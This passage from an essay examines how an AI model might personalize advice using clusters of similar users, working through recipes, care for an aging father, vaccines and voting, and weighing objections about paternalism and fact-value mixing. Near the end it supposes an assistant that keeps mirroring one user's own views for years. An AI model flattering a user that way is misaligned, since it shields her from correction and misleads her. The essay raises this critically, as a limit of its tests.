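Recipes are easy to personalize for taste, because a wrong guess about how much someone likes chili does little harm. But the safe temperature for cooking chicken is the same for everyone, even in a cluster of users who prefer it pink. Allergy information has to come from the user, since other people's tolerance of peanuts is no evidence of hers. Religious diets are less clear-cut. If nearly all of a user's neighbors avoid pork, leaving it out will probably do no harm, but the system would be guessing her religion. It could instead ask whether there is anything she doesn't eat.

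In the aging parent example, suppose a second woman lives in a community that expects children to take their parents in. She has told the assistant where she lives but has never rated an answer about family. Similar users strongly prefer advice on coping at home, users in other clusters prefer something else, and any mistake would affect her father too. The assistant can adopt a respectful tone, use examples of siblings who share the work, and discuss home care first and in the most detail. It should still mention paid help, day centers and care homes, with the reasons people give for and against each. It should also suggest finding out what her father wants, because neither her cluster nor the baseline contains that information.

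How her relatives would react to a care home is a fact that good advice takes into account, but whether their disapproval should decide the matter is a question of value. The Model Spec doesn't settle that question. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes acting with care as attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social norms. Here the norms and the father's circumstances may favor different answers. If she replies that she has decided to keep him at home, the assistant should help her do it well, since it would then be following her decision rather than her neighbors'.

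The vaccine question has a factual core, and a mistake could harm the child and other people. If most similar users distrust vaccines, that could be a good reason to change which information the assistant includes, but not to soften its conclusion. A parent who is worried about a particular ingredient needs an answer about that ingredient, and in the experiments on conspiracy theories, evidence tailored to each person's own reasons reduced belief. The child's health can also justify a different conclusion, since doctors generally don't give the measles vaccine to children with severely weakened immune systems. The assistant should adapt to such facts about the child, which it can't learn from other parents' preferences. If the parent asks whether the state should make the vaccine compulsory, that is a question of values, and the assistant should present the main positions.

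Clusters of similar users are bound to disagree about voting, and the result also affects people outside each cluster. Even a slant that changed only one vote in a thousand would change 10,000 votes among ten million users. The Princeton audit suggested that the slant came mostly from emphasis, so the assistant should not take its choice of issues or examples from similar users. It can let the user name the issues she cares about and then compare all the candidates on those issues in the same way.

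The case gets harder when she states her positions on five issues and asks which candidate is closest. The assistant can count the matches from her own answers and show its work, without drawing on similar users. But the count depends on how it words each issue, how it weighs the issues and what it leaves out, such as a candidate's honesty. The result is effectively a recommendation, and the tests permit it only because she asked.

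### The charge of paternalism

Someone who has built her life around her community's norms may want the advice from within them that these tests hold back. She may find it insulting when an assistant presents a duty she has never doubted as one option among several. The plural baseline also reflects someone's choices, so falling back on it partly replaces her community's influence with the developer's. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that serving everyone the majority's preferences is a form of manipulation through homogenization. It cites research in which, after extensive use of language models, nearly 70% more of people's essays stayed neutral on contested questions.

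Political philosophy supports both sides. Kirk and colleagues suggest that John Stuart Mill's harm principle could permit any personalization that harms nobody else, and that Kantian ethics could support a private right to personalization on grounds of autonomy, as long as it respects other people's dignity. They read Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas as placing the individual within a wider community, so that personal choices must serve the common good. In the care example, Mill's principle protects personalization less than it seems to, because the father may be harmed. The appeal to community is ambiguous, because the woman belongs both to a community that expects her to take him in and to a larger society that doesn't.

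The best reply to the objection is that the tests restrict the norms a system attributes to a user, not the norms she has chosen. If she asks how someone of her faith should think about her father's care, the assistant should answer from within that faith and include the disagreements among the faith's authorities. The Model Spec's warning about deciding what someone "really" wants also applies to pooling, because a system that concludes from other people's ratings that she must want the traditional answer is privately making that decision for her.

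This reply does not remove the whole burden. People whose norms match the baseline never have to explain themselves, while Kirk and colleagues point out that minority communities may need more personalization and have to do more of the work of adapting a system. Suppose 95 in 100 members of a community are content with its norm and five have doubts. A plural default mildly annoys the 95, while a default that follows the norm may deprive the five of the one private place where they could consider alternatives. The loss to the five seems to matter more, but someone who took the majority's offense more seriously could reasonably disagree.

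### Where facts and values mix

The tests also require someone to tell facts from values, and many questions contain both. Whether a vaccine is "safe" depends partly on how often it causes a fever, which is a fact, and partly on how much risk a person accepts in return for what benefit. Whoever classifies the question has considerable power. If they treat it as purely factual, they hide a judgment about acceptable risk. They can also make a factual error look like a respectable opinion by treating the question as purely a matter of value.

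It helps to separate the factual part of the question from the moral part. The daughter can find out, at least roughly, how often residents of a care home fall, what home care costs and what her father prefers, but she can't find out what she owes him in the same way. The assistant can give every user the same account of the facts and several views on the moral question. Some of the facts will still be uncertain. For example, if people in care homes die sooner than people who stay with their families, that may be partly because frailer people are more likely to move in. In such cases, falling back on the shared baseline means reporting the uncertainty, even to a cluster of users who are sure of the answer.

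People will also disagree about which questions the shared baseline should govern. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes handling such disputes through transparent deliberation and limits that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values. A fair procedure would make the decisions legitimate, but it could still assign a question to the baseline when it should be personalized, or the reverse.

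### Requests the tests cannot settle

An assistant can pass all five tests and still shield its user from correction. Suppose a woman who lives alone has rated hundreds of answers about her career and always prefers advice to work harder. The system borrows almost nothing from similar users, she bears most of the consequences, and she endorses the adaptation when she sees it. The assistant could pass the tests and go on agreeing with her for years, because they guard against borrowed norms but not against mirroring her own views.

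Clusters can also agree because they all share a mistake. In a society where nearly everyone accepted child labor, comparing clusters might have shown no dispute about it, and the baseline would probably have contained the same error.

Sometimes an assistant should fall back under these tests, but the shared baseline has no suitable answer. Suppose a user writes that her mother has died. Most similar users find comfort in religion, but she has never mentioned faith. The tests rule out a religious answer based on those users, but a secular answer would also be a guess, and a survey of views on death would be cruel. An assistant that is uncertain would usually ask which she prefers, but that may seem cold at such a moment. It could offer condolences that suit both religious and secular users and let her bring up faith if she wants to.
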